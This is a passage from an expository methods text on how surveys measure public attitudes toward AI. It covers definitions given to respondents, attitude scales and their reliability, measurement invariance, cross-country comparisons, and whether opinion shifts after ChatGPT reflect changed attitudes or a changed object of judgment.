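Their examples add more variation. Five applications can be chosen from 14 in 2,002 ways, about as many as there were people in the survey. On average, two respondents had fewer than two applications in common, and about one pair in sixteen had none. The random draw prevents any single application from dominating the result, and would also make it possible to test whether particular examples raise or lower support. About 700 people should have seen each application and about 1,300 should not have, which is enough to detect a difference of six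 or seven points in support. *General attitudes toward AI* gives results for the whole sample and for demographic groups, but not by the examples people saw.

The Tübingen researchers defined the term and also asked people to name their favourite AI system. They then inserted that name into later questions, so a person who chose Claude rated how trustworthy Claude is. This settles what is being judged better than any definition. But people who didn't use such systems rated "AI systems" in general on the same list of adjectives. If users gave higher ratings, that could be because they like AI more, or because they were rating a favourite product while non-users rated a whole category.

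The researchers also excluded people who neither used language-based AI nor were open to using it in the next couple of months. That makes sense in a study of how use develops, but it removes many of the people most likely to dislike these systems. A national poll with the same primer but without this filter would probably find less favourable attitudes.

Questionnaires can define the property being judged as well as the machine. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers when AI might be capable of subjective experience. They defined this as having one's own point of view, from which one can perceive things and feel pleasure or pain. The typical member of the public thought there was a 5% chance that AI systems already had it and a 60% chance that they would by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people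 may be more sceptical if a definition emphasises pleasure and pain. Even a clear definition of experience would not show which machines people imagined for 2100.

### How one organisation chose its definition

Earlier research by the FrameWorks Institute suggested that people use "artificial intelligence" as shorthand for any exciting new technology and overlook the predictive systems that public bodies use to make decisions. The institute wanted a definition that would correct this, and it tested one before recommending it.

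*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people recruited through Prolific first defined AI in their own words. Their definitions had four main themes: AI imitates human intelligence, people create and program it, it is a form of computation, and it is a sentient being that acts by itself. These themes concern what AI is like more than which products count as AI. If two people define AI as computation, one could picture a chatbot and the other a credit-scoring program.

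The participants then rated their agreement with nine statements, including that AI can develop a consciousness, that its results are always accurate and that it searches for patterns in data. After some unrelated questions, each person read one of five definitions, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. All five definitions described AI as something that finds patterns or connections in large amounts of data. One added that AI can't make meaning or predictions as humans can, and another that AI has no awareness or consciousness as humans do.

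The institute concluded that reading any such definition was enough to improve people's understanding, but only 21% of participants said that their understanding had changed. The answers to the nine statements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone read a definition and there was no group to show how answers would have changed without one. People who see the same statements twice in a few minutes may think harder the second time or guess what the researchers want. Participants had also just read that AI finds patterns in data, so those who agreed that it searches for patterns in data may only have remembered the sentence.

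The random assignment can still show which wording worked best, though with only about 50 people per definition. The institute favoured two definitions, one calling AI a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data and the other the one about awareness. Both reduced people's tendency to think of AI as conscious.

The FrameWorks Institute chose its definition to draw attention to bias and regulation and away from what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". In its interviews, people who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured on reading that AI isn't conscious. The institute counts this as a success, and for a campaign about bias it may be one. But a pollster who included that statement before a question about loss of control would reduce the fear the question was meant to measure. AI's lack of consciousness is also a poor reason to feel reassured, because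 a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to escape human control.

Any definition emphasises some features of AI, and any list of examples puts some uses in people's minds, so the primer wouldn't be neutral even without the sentence about consciousness. Zhang and Dafoe's list included translation, which most Americans expect to do more good than harm, and disease diagnosis, which probably makes a good impression too. Some of the support they measured may have come from the examples.

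### Whether respondents take a definition in

A definition can settle what respondents are judging only if they read it and keep it in mind. The best way to measure how much a primer changes answers is to give it to a random part of the sample and nothing to the rest. The FrameWorks Institute did this in the first of three larger experiments, with 1,557 US adults. It tested six messages, two of them bare definitions, against a control group that read nothing. Participants who got a message had to keep it on screen for at least 30 seconds before they answered questions about bias in AI, policies to regulate it and common misconceptions.

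The institute reports that a definition alone did not seem to be enough to make people understand that AI can be biased. In a later experiment, it tested longer messages that followed the definition with a description of the people who select the data, design the system and interpret the results. Compared with the control group, agreement that AI doesn't need humans was about 4% lower after one version and 6% lower after another. If several paragraphs on the role of humans change that belief so little, a single sentence at the top of a poll may not do much to change what people picture.

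How much a primer changes a poll also depends on what people would have pictured without it. Suppose a definition rules out robots, and a share *t* of the people who would have pictured them accept it and answer like everyone else. In the terms of the earlier formula, published concern then falls by

*t* × *p* × (*r* − *f*).

If 8% of people would have pictured robots (*p*), half of them accept the definition (*t*), and concern is 90% among those who picture robots (*r*) and 50% among the rest (*f*), the definition lowers overall concern by only 1.6 points. An experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that change. So if a primer makes no visible difference, people may have ignored it, or they may have accepted it when few of them had been picturing robots.

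To tell these apart, researchers have to check what people took from the primer. The Tübingen questionnaire has an attention check in which participants must enter "Strawberry" as their favourite ice cream. This catches people who aren't reading, but someone can pass it and still think about robots. The questionnaire also includes reminders of what "AI" means, which may help people who forget. A more direct check would be to ask respondents, after the primer, which items on a list count as AI in the survey, and to include some that the definition excludes.

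People may also understand a definition but not apply it. Zhang and Dafoe defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population, then asked respondents about 15 such risks. Even with this definition, the answers are hard to take literally. If the risks are treated as independent, the average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. The researchers suggest that people may think the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have chosen answers near the middle of the scale. Respondents may also have taken "significant" harm to mean something fairly minor, but Zhang and Dafoe doubt this because people rated the harm as moderate to severe.

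### Asking about named uses

When a question names a use of AI, people don't have to remember a definition to know what they are judging. In August 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the future effects of AI in general and of particular types. For AI in general, 37% expected its effects on society to be more negative than positive or entirely negative, and 21% expected the reverse. Views of the particular types were slightly better. Most people expected translation tools to do more good than harm. For each of the other types, roughly equal shares expected mostly good effects, mostly bad effects and an even mixture.

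People seem to rate AI in general lower than nearly all of these types, which suggests that they don't judge it by averaging their views of each type. They may have been thinking of something that wasn't on the list, such as a superhuman machine, or of what all the types might do together, much as a person can accept each camera on a street and still object to constant surveillance.

Another explanation is that some types of AI count for more than others in people's idea of it. Driverless cars, customer support chatbots and facial recognition had the worst ratings, and the first two were also the technologies that Americans most readily recognised as AI that month. If the most recognisable kinds of AI are also among the least popular, they will lower opinion of AI in general, while people may give AI little credit for the translation tools they like. The general and specific ratings differed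 only slightly, though, so a modest explanation would be enough.

Dreksler and colleagues' overview confirms that support for AI varies widely with the field and the task, partly because people think machines are better suited to some jobs than others. Some surveys therefore ask about specific uses. From 2020 to 2024, a German project regularly asked a thousand people whether AI should be used in particular areas, among other questions, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have asked the British public about separate uses. A hospital or police force that wants to know whether people will accept a system it plans to buy can learn much more from such questions than from a national figure for concern about AI.

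When a survey names specific uses of AI, the results depend on which uses the researcher chooses. The same public will look enthusiastic in a survey about translation, cancer screening and flood warnings, and hostile in one about facial recognition, driverless cars and customer chatbots. This can happen without any dishonesty, because researchers tend to ask about uses that are already in the news or that interest their funders. Respondents can't report a worry about a use that nobody mentions.

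Named uses can also be vaguer than they seem. "Facial recognition" could mean unlocking one's own phone or police scanning a crowd, and people who accept the first may well reject the second. A fuller question would specify who uses the system, on whom, and whether a person can overrule it. Each detail makes it clearer what respondents are judging, but their answers then apply to fewer real systems.

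Lists of uses also go out of date quickly. A British government survey that ran from 2019 to 2022 asked about computer apps that recognise speech and answer questions. In 2019 this would have suggested Siri or Alexa, but the same words now describe ChatGPT, a very different product. If the government repeated the question today and got a different result, it couldn't assume that people had changed their minds. Product names change too. The Tübingen list of favourite systems labels Copilot "formerly Bing Chat" and Google Gemini "formerly Bard". A pollster therefore has to choose between keeping an old list to allow comparisons over time and updating it to include what people now use.

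Finally, answers about separate uses don't add up to a verdict on AI. An overall score would have to be a weighted average,

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where each *s* is the support for one use and each *w* is its weight. Equal weights would count song recommendations as much as weapons. Weights based on how many people use a system would give little importance to a rare but dangerous one. The respondents could choose the weights themselves, but then they would be doing much the same thing as when they answer a general question.

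### Anchoring vignettes

Even when respondents all picture the same use of AI, they may interpret the answer scale differently. One person might say he is "very concerned" about anything he dislikes, while another saves the phrase for emergencies. Anchoring vignettes can help detect this. They are short descriptions of example cases that every respondent rates on the same scale as the main question. Since everyone rates the same cases, differences in their ratings should reflect differences in how they interpret the scale.

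Suppose a survey asks how concerned people are about AI at their workplace, from 1 to 5. It also asks them to rate two cases. In the milder one, a film service uses a customer's viewing history to suggest films. In the more serious one, a police computer selects people for questioning and no officer reviews its choices. Let *y* be a person's answer about the workplace, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ the same person's ratings of the milder and the more serious case. The researcher replaces *y* with a score that shows where it falls in relation to the two cases:

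- 1 if *y* is below *z*₁
- 2 if *y* equals *z*₁
- 3 if *y* is between *z*₁ and *z*₂
- 4 if *y* equals *z*₂
- 5 if *y* is above *z*₂

Dora, an invented respondent, answers 4 about her workplace and rates the cases 2 and 4, so her score is 4. Emil answers 3 but rates the cases 1 and 2, so his score is 5. Dora seems more concerned on the original scale, but Emil is more concerned relative to the two cases, because he finds AI at his workplace more worrying than the police computer.

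The correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the cases as for their own situation, and that they all understand each case alike. The second assumption is doubtful for the police computer, because people who trust the police may imagine a more careful system than people who don't. Some respondents will also rate the film service as at least as worrying as the police computer, and the scores above don't work well for them.

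Hubbard and colleagues found that explaining the answer labels changed more answers than explaining what the question was about, which suggests that differences in how people understand the labels are worth correcting. Vignettes might be especially useful in comparisons between countries, where translations of "concerned" or "nervous" may differ in strength.

Ratings of example cases, collected only to adjust the main answer, can't correct for people having different things in mind when they hear "AI". Suppose Ana and Ben both dread robots and like film software. Both would give the film service a 1 and the police computer, say, a 4. If the main question is about AI in general, Ana thinks of robots and answers 5, while Ben thinks of film software and answers 1. Their corrected scores are 5 and 2, so they still seem to disagree. A researcher might even be more confident that they disagree,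 having ruled out a difference in how they use the scale. Their ratings of the two cases reflect their views more accurately, because Ana and Ben agree on both.

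## Attitude scales and comparisons between groups

Psychologists usually ask several questions to measure an attitude and combine the answers, so that a slip or a misreading on one item matters less. For AI, they use general attitude scales, which are sets of statements about "AI" as such that give each person one or two scores. Researchers use the scores to compare old with young or one country with another, and to predict who will accept new products. Adding items reduces random error, but it does not help if people picture different things when they read "AI" and each person pictures the same thing throughout.

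### Four scales and what respondents read first

Schepman and Rodway's *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020) presented the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), one of the most widely cited scales. The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) is much shorter than the GAAIS. Two later scales are the AIAS-4, from Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (2023), and the ATTARI-12, from Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues' *Attitudes towards AI* (2024).

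| Scale | Items | Scores | Sample items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20, rated 1 to 5 | Positive (12 items) and negative (8 items) | "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people" |
| ATAI | 5, rated 0 to 10 | Acceptance (2 items) and fear (3 items) | "I trust artificial intelligence"; "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" |
| AIAS-4 | 4, rated 1 to 10 | One | "I believe that AI will improve my life" |
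| ATTARI-12 | 12, rated 1 to 5 | One | "I am afraid of AI"; "AI offers solutions to many world problems" |

None of these sample statements names a product. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), which presents a rival scale, argues that most of the ATAI's items do not specify a type of AI and that the GAAIS is too general to measure attitudes toward any one type.

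What respondents see before answering can make up for a missing definition or add to the confusion. The ATAI consists of five sentences and does not define AI, but in the study that introduced it, respondents first saw pictures and descriptions of self-driving cars, two voice assistants and two humanoid robots. Grassini gave participants an overview of AI that mentioned virtual assistants, recommendation algorithms, grammar checkers and chatbots.

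Stein and colleagues aimed to measure attitudes to AI as a set of capabilities, regardless of its use or whether it has a body. They cite the GAAIS as a precedent for introducing AI before the items, and they treat their own introduction as part of the scale. The introduction, on Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page, states that AI lets machines sense, act, learn and adapt "in an autonomous, human-like way", and that it may be part of a computer or online platform, or of other devices "such as robots". Mentioning robots works against the scale's aim, because it can bring a robot to mind for someone who had been thinking only of film suggestions.

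Grassini's scale originally had a fifth item, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". Grassini dropped it because it correlated weakly with the other four, which are all favourable to AI. The item may have fitted badly because people who had just read about grammar checkers pictured a different machine when they read the word "threat". Dropping it made the scale more consistent but left no direct question about danger. Cronbach and Meehl's warning about internal consistency applies to this kind of trade-off.

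### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

*α* = [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)].

If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out much further, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers generally accept an alpha of 0.70 or more. The ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.93 among 490 Americans. According to *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits*, the two GAAIS scores had alphas of 0.88 and 0.83 in the first validation.

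A high alpha can come entirely from differences in what people picture. Suppose everyone in a sample holds the same views, disliking robots and liking chatbots. They rate four statements from 1 to 5, with 5 the most favourable. The half who picture robots give answers centred on 2, and the half who picture chatbots give answers centred on 4. For each statement, a quarter of each half, chosen at random, answers one point below that half's centre, and another quarter answers one point above.

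Each item then has a variance of 1.5, of which 1 comes from the gap between the halves and 0.5 from the random part. The four item variances add up to 6. In the total score the gap between the halves is four times as wide, so it contributes a variance of 16, while the random parts contribute only 2. The variance of the total is 18, and

*α* = (4/3) × (1 − 6/18) = 0.89.

That would count as a very reliable scale. But if the researcher had asked everyone to think of chatbots, the variance of the total would be 2, the item variances would also add up to 2, and alpha would be 0. The scale is consistent only because each person keeps the same referent in mind throughout, so it separates people by what they picture, even though they don't disagree about any one referent.

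Real respondents have different attitudes, so actual scales are unlikely to be this bad. But alpha alone can't show how much of a scale's consistency comes from respondents' attitudes and how much from what they picture.

### What factor analysis tests

Factor analysis tests how many underlying variables, or factors, are needed to explain the correlations among the items. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher looks for the number of factors that best describes the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies a structure in advance and measures how well it fits. Each item has a loading, which shows how strongly it is related to its factor.

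In the invented sample, every pair of items correlates at 0.67, and a single factor explains this perfectly. A researcher would probably name this factor "attitude toward AI", but the analysis shows only that something makes the answers rise and fall together.

Specialists have not agreed on whether attitudes to AI have one factor or two. In Schepman and Rodway's *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022), a confirmatory analysis supported separate positive and negative factors. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2025), Arees, Guntín and colleagues tested a translation on 644 people. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.90, a one-factor model scored 0.63 and a two-factor model scored 0.85. The two-factor model reached 0.93 only after the researchers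 dropped four of the 20 items and allowed for extra similarity within three pairs of the remaining items.

Stein and colleagues consider accepting and fearing AI to be two ends of one attitude, but a single factor also fitted their own scale poorly, at 0.85. When they added a second factor for the negatively worded items, the fit rose to 0.98. The second factor accounted for about 21% of the items' shared variance. They attribute it to wording and regard the scale as essentially a measure of one attitude.

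Two factors could also appear because favourable and unfavourable statements make respondents think of different technologies. A statement about economic opportunities may bring to mind office software, and one about spying may bring to mind cameras that recognise faces. Someone who approves of the software and fears the cameras will seem ambivalent about AI without having mixed feelings about either. The correlations among the items could be much the same under either explanation.

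### The case for a general disposition

People may have a general attitude to AI, much as someone can be nervous of dogs without having a particular dog in mind. Knowing that someone is nervous of dogs helps to predict how they will react to a terrier. If news, films and experience likewise leave people with a general liking or dislike for AI, that feeling will affect their view of whatever they picture, and differences in what they picture will matter less.

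Some of the evidence suggests that ATTARI-12 measures a general attitude to AI. Stein and colleagues found that its scores correlated at 0.68 with attitudes to robots and 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants, while the latter two correlated at only 0.44 with each other. If a general attitude were all that connected attitudes to robots and voice assistants, they should correlate at about 0.41 (0.68 × 0.60), which is very close to the observed figure. The scores were also fairly stable, correlating at 0.80 when 150 German students completed the scale twice, about a month apart.

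Other general scales predict acceptance of particular applications too. In *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested a six-item scale, developed partly at the University of Mannheim, on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the US. A single-factor model fitted the data very well. People with greater digital competence tended to score higher, and scores predicted acceptance of several AI applications. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that both scores from a ten-item GAAIS predicted how comfortable people were with seven types of application in a representative British sample of 500. A government that wants early warning of resistance can use such a score without knowing what respondents had in mind. LMU's *Measuring attitudes towards AI*, a page about the Mannheim scale, describes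 plans to include an adapted version in a national Dutch panel in late 2025.

However, respondents picturing different things could produce much the same correlations as a general disposition. Suppose that half of Stein and colleagues' respondents judged only robots when they completed the ATTARI-12, and half judged only voice assistants. For the first half, the scale would measure the attitude to robots. For the second, it would measure the attitude to voice assistants, which correlates with the attitude to robots at 0.44. If the two halves gave similar ratings on average, the scale's correlation with attitudes to robots over the whole sample would be midway between 1 and 0.44, or 0.72, and the same would hold for voice assistants. Measurement error of the size seen among the German students would reduce both figures to about 0.64, close to the observed correlations of 0.68 and 0.60.

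The disposition may also not be specific to AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional answers from 24 countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Of the characteristics they examined, optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity. Someone who likes new technology will tend to favour both robots and chatbots.

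### How high a correlation would have to be

Suppose the same people complete a scale once about robots and once about chatbots, and the two sets of scores have the same average and spread. If the sets correlate at *ρ*, the typical change in one person's score is √(1 − *ρ*) times the typical difference between two respondents rating the same machine. At 0.44, the correlation for robots and voice assistants, the change is 75% as large as that difference. At 0.80 it is 45%, and at 0.99 it is 10%.

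No scale will reach a correlation of 0.99, because people's answers vary a little even when they judge the same thing twice. A fairer standard is the correlation between two rounds of answers about the same referent. For the ATTARI-12, that might be about 0.80, assuming the German students pictured the same thing both times. If answers about robots and chatbots correlated that highly and had the same average, the referent would make no detectable difference.

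Correlations between scales that both use the term "AI" don't help to settle this, because a respondent could carry the same picture from one questionnaire to the other. Arees and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.77 between the GAAIS and the ATAI. Scales for large language models offer a better comparison. In *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues gave 576 Chinese users the ATAI and two adaptations of it, one about language models in general and one about the model each person used most. Acceptance of AI correlated at 0.81 with acceptance of language models in general and at 0.80 with acceptance of the person's main model. For fear, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.78.

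Part of this agreement comes from the scales' shared wording, although the figures look high enough to meet the standard. The adaptations keep the ATAI's five statements and only replace "artificial intelligence" with a pronoun, so that "I trust artificial intelligence" becomes "I trust them". In Chinese, the two adaptations have identical items and differ only in the instruction above them. People who expect computers of any kind to cause unemployment will agree with the statement about job losses every time. The usual correction for measurement error, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas, gives about 1.2 for both acceptance and fear of language models in general. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so something besides the general attitudes must be linking the answers, probably the repeated sentences.

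The survey also began with a description of language models that named ChatGPT, DeepSeek and others, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't use such models. Many participants may therefore have pictured a chatbot when they read "artificial intelligence". If so, the high correlations show that participants pictured the same thing throughout, and can't be used to judge what happens when that changes.

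Correlations also don't measure differences in averages. If everyone feared language models exactly one point less than AI, the correlation would be perfect, but a poll would still give different results for the two. AlShakhsi and colleagues' participants scored an average of 8.4 out of 30 for fear of AI and 7.1 for fear of language models in general, a larger difference than chance would plausibly produce.

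A proper test would randomly assign people to complete the same scale about either robots or chatbots. A month later, half of each group would complete it about the other machine, and the rest would repeat it about the same one, to measure how much answers change even when the machine doesn't.

### Items borrowed from robots

Some researchers have adapted older questionnaires about robots to ask about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* (2025), Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues started with 96 statements, some new and some reworded from robot scales. They gave them to 604 US adults and cut the list to eight positive and eight negative items. They used Rasch analysis, which checks whether responses to each item fit a model that places both people and items on a single scale from least to most favourable.

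Researchers who change "robots" to "AI" in a survey item assume that it still measures the same kind of concern. That is reasonable for "Robots will take people's jobs", but less so for an invented item such as "I would be nervous standing next to a robot". Some AI, such as a recommender system, has no physical presence, so respondents trying to make sense of the reworded item will probably picture a robot. A list of items based on robots may also leave out worries that robots don't raise, such as false answers that sound confident, though Krägeloh and colleagues wrote new items to cover themes specific to AI.

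Rasch analysis can identify items that fit badly with the rest, but it can't show whether a reworded item means what the original meant, because everyone in the sample saw the AI version. The researchers would have to give some people the robot version and compare the responses to find that out.

### Measurement invariance

Before comparing the average scores of two groups, researchers should check that the scale works the same way in both. They use a simple model of how a person answers an item:

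*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*.

Here *x* is the answer, *η* is the person's attitude, and *λ* is the item's loading. The intercept *τ* is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers test for invariance in steps, each adding a condition to the one before:

- Configural invariance: the same items belong to the same factors in every group.
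- Metric invariance: each item's *λ* is equal across groups.
- Scalar invariance: each item's *τ* is equal too.
- Strict invariance: the variance of each item's *ε* is also equal.

Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. For example, people in a country with high unemployment might more readily agree that AI will cause many job losses than people elsewhere who view AI equally favourably. The statement's intercept, *τ*, would then differ between the countries, and the one with high unemployment would look more hostile to AI than it is. The ATAI lacked scalar invariance across samples from Germany, China and the UK, where its loadings were equal but its intercepts were not. Average acceptance was 6.9 out of 10 in China, 4.8 in Germany and 5.2 in the UK, but it is hard to know how much of that gap reflects attitudes. Many of the Chinese participants also came from a university that specialises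 in technology.

A scale can pass all of these tests even when two groups are judging different machines. Suppose that older people picture robots, younger people picture chatbots, and everyone rates chatbots one point higher than robots on every item. The loadings, intercepts and residual variances are equal across the groups, so the scale is strictly invariant. A researcher would conclude that older people have a less favourable attitude to AI, although the two groups would have scored the same if they had judged the same machine. The *η* in the model represents whatever moves all the answers together, which can be a difference in what people picture as well as a difference in attitude.

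AlShakhsi and colleagues compared 423 people who used language models less often with 153 who used them more. They found invariance at every level and inferred that both groups interpreted acceptance and fear in the same way. That may be true, since their introduction and instructions named what people were to judge, but the test can't establish it. The result was also a little less clear than they suggest, because at two steps fit worsened by more than the limit of 0.010 they had set, though by no more than a looser limit of 0.020 that they also mention.

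If picturing a robot raises agreement about job losses but hardly affects trust, the items will shift unevenly, and the researcher will see from the failed test that something is wrong. The test therefore detects some differences in what respondents picture, but not those that shift every item in the same direction by a similar amount.

### Comparing ages

Older people often score lower on attitude scales, but the gap can be small. In Stein and colleagues' personality study of 298 Americans, age correlated at −0.12 with ATTARI-12 scores and accounted for between 1% and 2% of their variance. In their earlier sample of 490, recruited through the same website, the correlation was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Chance could explain the difference between the two results.

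Older Americans are less likely to think first of software that generates text, so even a reliable age gap in attitude scores might partly reflect what people picture. Standard checks would not rule this out. Novotny and colleagues found no meaningful differential item functioning in the Mannheim scale, meaning that people with the same overall attitude answered each item similarly regardless of group. But if older people picture something they like less, their item answers and overall scores would fall together, and the items would still appear to work the same way across age groups.

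Respondents picture a narrower range of things when a survey item names a specific use of AI. In *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) developed a nine-item version of the ATTARI with three items each on work, healthcare and education. The scale was invariant across age, sex, education and employment among 1,083 people in Germany. A difference between older and younger respondents on the healthcare items would be easier to interpret than a difference on the ATTARI-12, although some respondents may still picture a surgical robot and others a program that reads X-rays.

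### Comparing countries

Translation adds to these difficulties when surveys compare countries. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. They ran the survey in July 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and deliberately left AI undefined to reflect how people encounter the term in real life. The table shows the share of people aware of AI who expected it to be mostly good for society, and the share of all respondents who expressed each of four feelings in answer to an open question.

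| Country | Mostly good | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18% | 17% | 9% | 31% | 22% |
| Canada | 20% | 14% | 9% | 33% | 21% |
| United States | 21% | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% |
| South Korea | 23% | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% |
| France | 18% | 10% | 11% | 31% | 20% |
| Brazil | 38% | 23% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| India | 51% | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 25% | 11% | 11% | 19% |

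South Koreans were the least likely to call AI exciting and the most likely to call it useful. They often mentioned AI assistants and home automation, and Kelley and colleagues suggest that this may make AI a more familiar, everyday technology there. If so, South Koreans' answers differ at least partly because they have different technologies in mind. A South Korean who thinks of checking the contents of the fridge by phone and an American who thinks of the Terminator would probably feel differently about AI, even if they agreed about both machines.

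Other remarks show how much respondents' ideas of AI could vary. One Australian could think only of chess programs. A Brazilian brought up the Boeing 737 Max, which had crashed twice, and a Nigerian mentioned an app that undresses people in photographs. Single remarks can't show how common each idea was in a country, but people in every country often described computers or robots that think for themselves, which suggests that their ideas also overlapped a good deal.

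Kelley and colleagues had tried a version with a definition of AI in a pilot survey of 1,300 Americans, and the answers were similar with and without it. This is mildly reassuring about the American results, but it does not show that Indians and South Koreans understood the term alike. The pilot was also run before ChatGPT could have influenced what respondents pictured.

The samples differed as well. Indian respondents were 70% male and averaged 30 years old, while American respondents were 49% male and averaged 44. Online panels in poorer countries lean towards city dwellers, and Kelley and colleagues warn that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers meant to please. Kelley and colleagues took more care over translation than most pollsters do, and had specialists specify how to translate key terms into each language. Even so, the gap between 51% in India and 18% in France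 could owe a lot to who responded and how they tend to answer surveys.

Flanders and Nungsari's data are much more recent, from fieldwork that began in 2024 and 2025, and cover more countries. But the data include only one question, on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose a side, 57% chose "good". Researchers cannot test a single question for invariance, because the test depends on how several items relate to one another. Flanders and Nungsari also point out that the survey's documentation does not establish that the translations are equivalent.

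The estimated share of people able to judge AI can change by as much as 32 percentage points depending on how the researchers treat "don't know" answers. Another 4,730 respondents said they had not heard of AI. None of them were in Morocco or Singapore, which may be due to the questionnaire rather than because everyone there had heard of AI.

Flanders and Nungsari rely more on comparing people within countries than on ranking countries, which is safer because people in the same country have usually read the same words. Optimism about science was among the leading predictors of a favourable view of AI in every country, but it mattered most in a group of more secular countries. A more religious group had the most favourable view of AI without being especially optimistic about science. Flanders and Nungsari explain such patterns by differences in values and institutions. People in the more religious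 countries might also have been judging something other than a scientific advance, such as a convenient app or a way around corrupt officials. An open question about what respondents pictured, with answers coded the same way everywhere, would let researchers compare people in different countries who had the same kind of machine in mind.

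## Before and after ChatGPT: changed attitudes or a changed object

According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023. Answers about AI can differ between two countries, or between two years in the same country, because people picture different machines. Americans may have come to think worse of what they already pictured, or they may have begun to picture something else.

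### A new judgment or a new object

The psychologist Solomon Asch described this problem in 1940. He asked students to rank professions, telling one group that other students had ranked politics first and another group that they had ranked it last. The students' own rankings moved towards what he had told them. When he asked what they had been thinking of, the first group tended to mention statesmen and the second ordinary party politicians. Asch described this as a change in the object being judged, since the students' opinion of either kind of politician need not have changed.

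Attitude change means that people judge the same thing differently, while object change means that they are judging a different thing under the same name.

In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager made a finer distinction for researchers who evaluate training in organisations. Suppose a manager rates her team's cooperation 3 out of 5 before a course and 4 afterwards. If she understands the question and the scale as she did before, and thinks the team has improved, the rise is alpha change. If the course has shown her much worse teams, so that the same behaviour now seems to deserve a 4, the rise is beta change. If the course has given her a new idea of what cooperation is, the change is gamma change, and the two ratings can't be compared.

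Attitude change corresponds to alpha change, and object change is a form of gamma change. Beta change could also affect polls about AI. For example, people who have read warnings about human extinction may start to reserve "concerned" for more serious fears. Anchoring vignettes can help detect this shift in how people use the word, but not a change in what they take "AI" to mean.

### Splitting a change into two parts

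If pollsters recorded what people had in mind, they could calculate how much of a change came from each source. Let *w* be the share of respondents who picture a particular referent, and *a* the share of those respondents who support AI. Overall support is the sum of *w* × *a* over all the referents, as in the weighted average for a single survey. The change between two surveys is then

∑ (change in *w*) × (mean *a*) + ∑ (mean *w*) × (change in *a*),

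where each mean is halfway between the earlier and the later value. The first sum is the part due to object change, and the second the part due to attitude change. Demographers have long used this formula, which Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, to compare rates in populations with different make-ups.

In the invented case below, everyone pictures robots, recommender systems or chatbots, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

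| Referent | Share who picture it | Support among them | Due to object change | Due to attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 50%, then 20% | 30%, then 25% | −8.25 | −1.75 |
| Recommender systems | 20%, then 10% | 60%, then 55% | −5.75 | −0.75 |
| Chatbots | 30%, then 70% | 50%, then 45% | +19.00 | −2.50 |
| Everyone | | 42%, then 42% | +5.00 | −5.00 |

Support for every kind of AI falls by 5 points, but overall support stays at 42% because many people now picture chatbots instead of robots, the least popular kind. A pollster with only the overall figure would report no change. If support for each kind had stayed the same, this shift in what people picture would have raised the overall figure to 47%, and the pollster would have reported that the public had become more supportive of AI.

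The formula has two weaknesses. First, it compares groups, and most people who picture chatbots in the second survey were not picturing them at the time of the first. If support for chatbots among these newcomers had always been about 41%, their arrival would lower the group's support from 50% to 45% without anyone changing their mind. Second, the split between attitude change and object change depends on how finely the researcher divides the referents. ChatGPT can do far more now than it could in 2022. If someone judges it more harshly for that reason, the formula counts this as attitude change when "chatbots" is a single category, but as object change when each version is a separate one.

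No major poll recorded what respondents pictured as AI both before and after ChatGPT's release, so nobody can fill in such a table with real numbers. Researchers instead have surveys that repeated a question and kept some things fixed.

### The Swiss study

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* is one of the more careful of these comparisons. A survey company asked 1,514 people in Switzerland about their acceptance of AI in January and February 2022, and asked 1,488 the same questions in July and August 2023. The researchers weighted both samples to match the population in age, gender, language region, education and political orientation.

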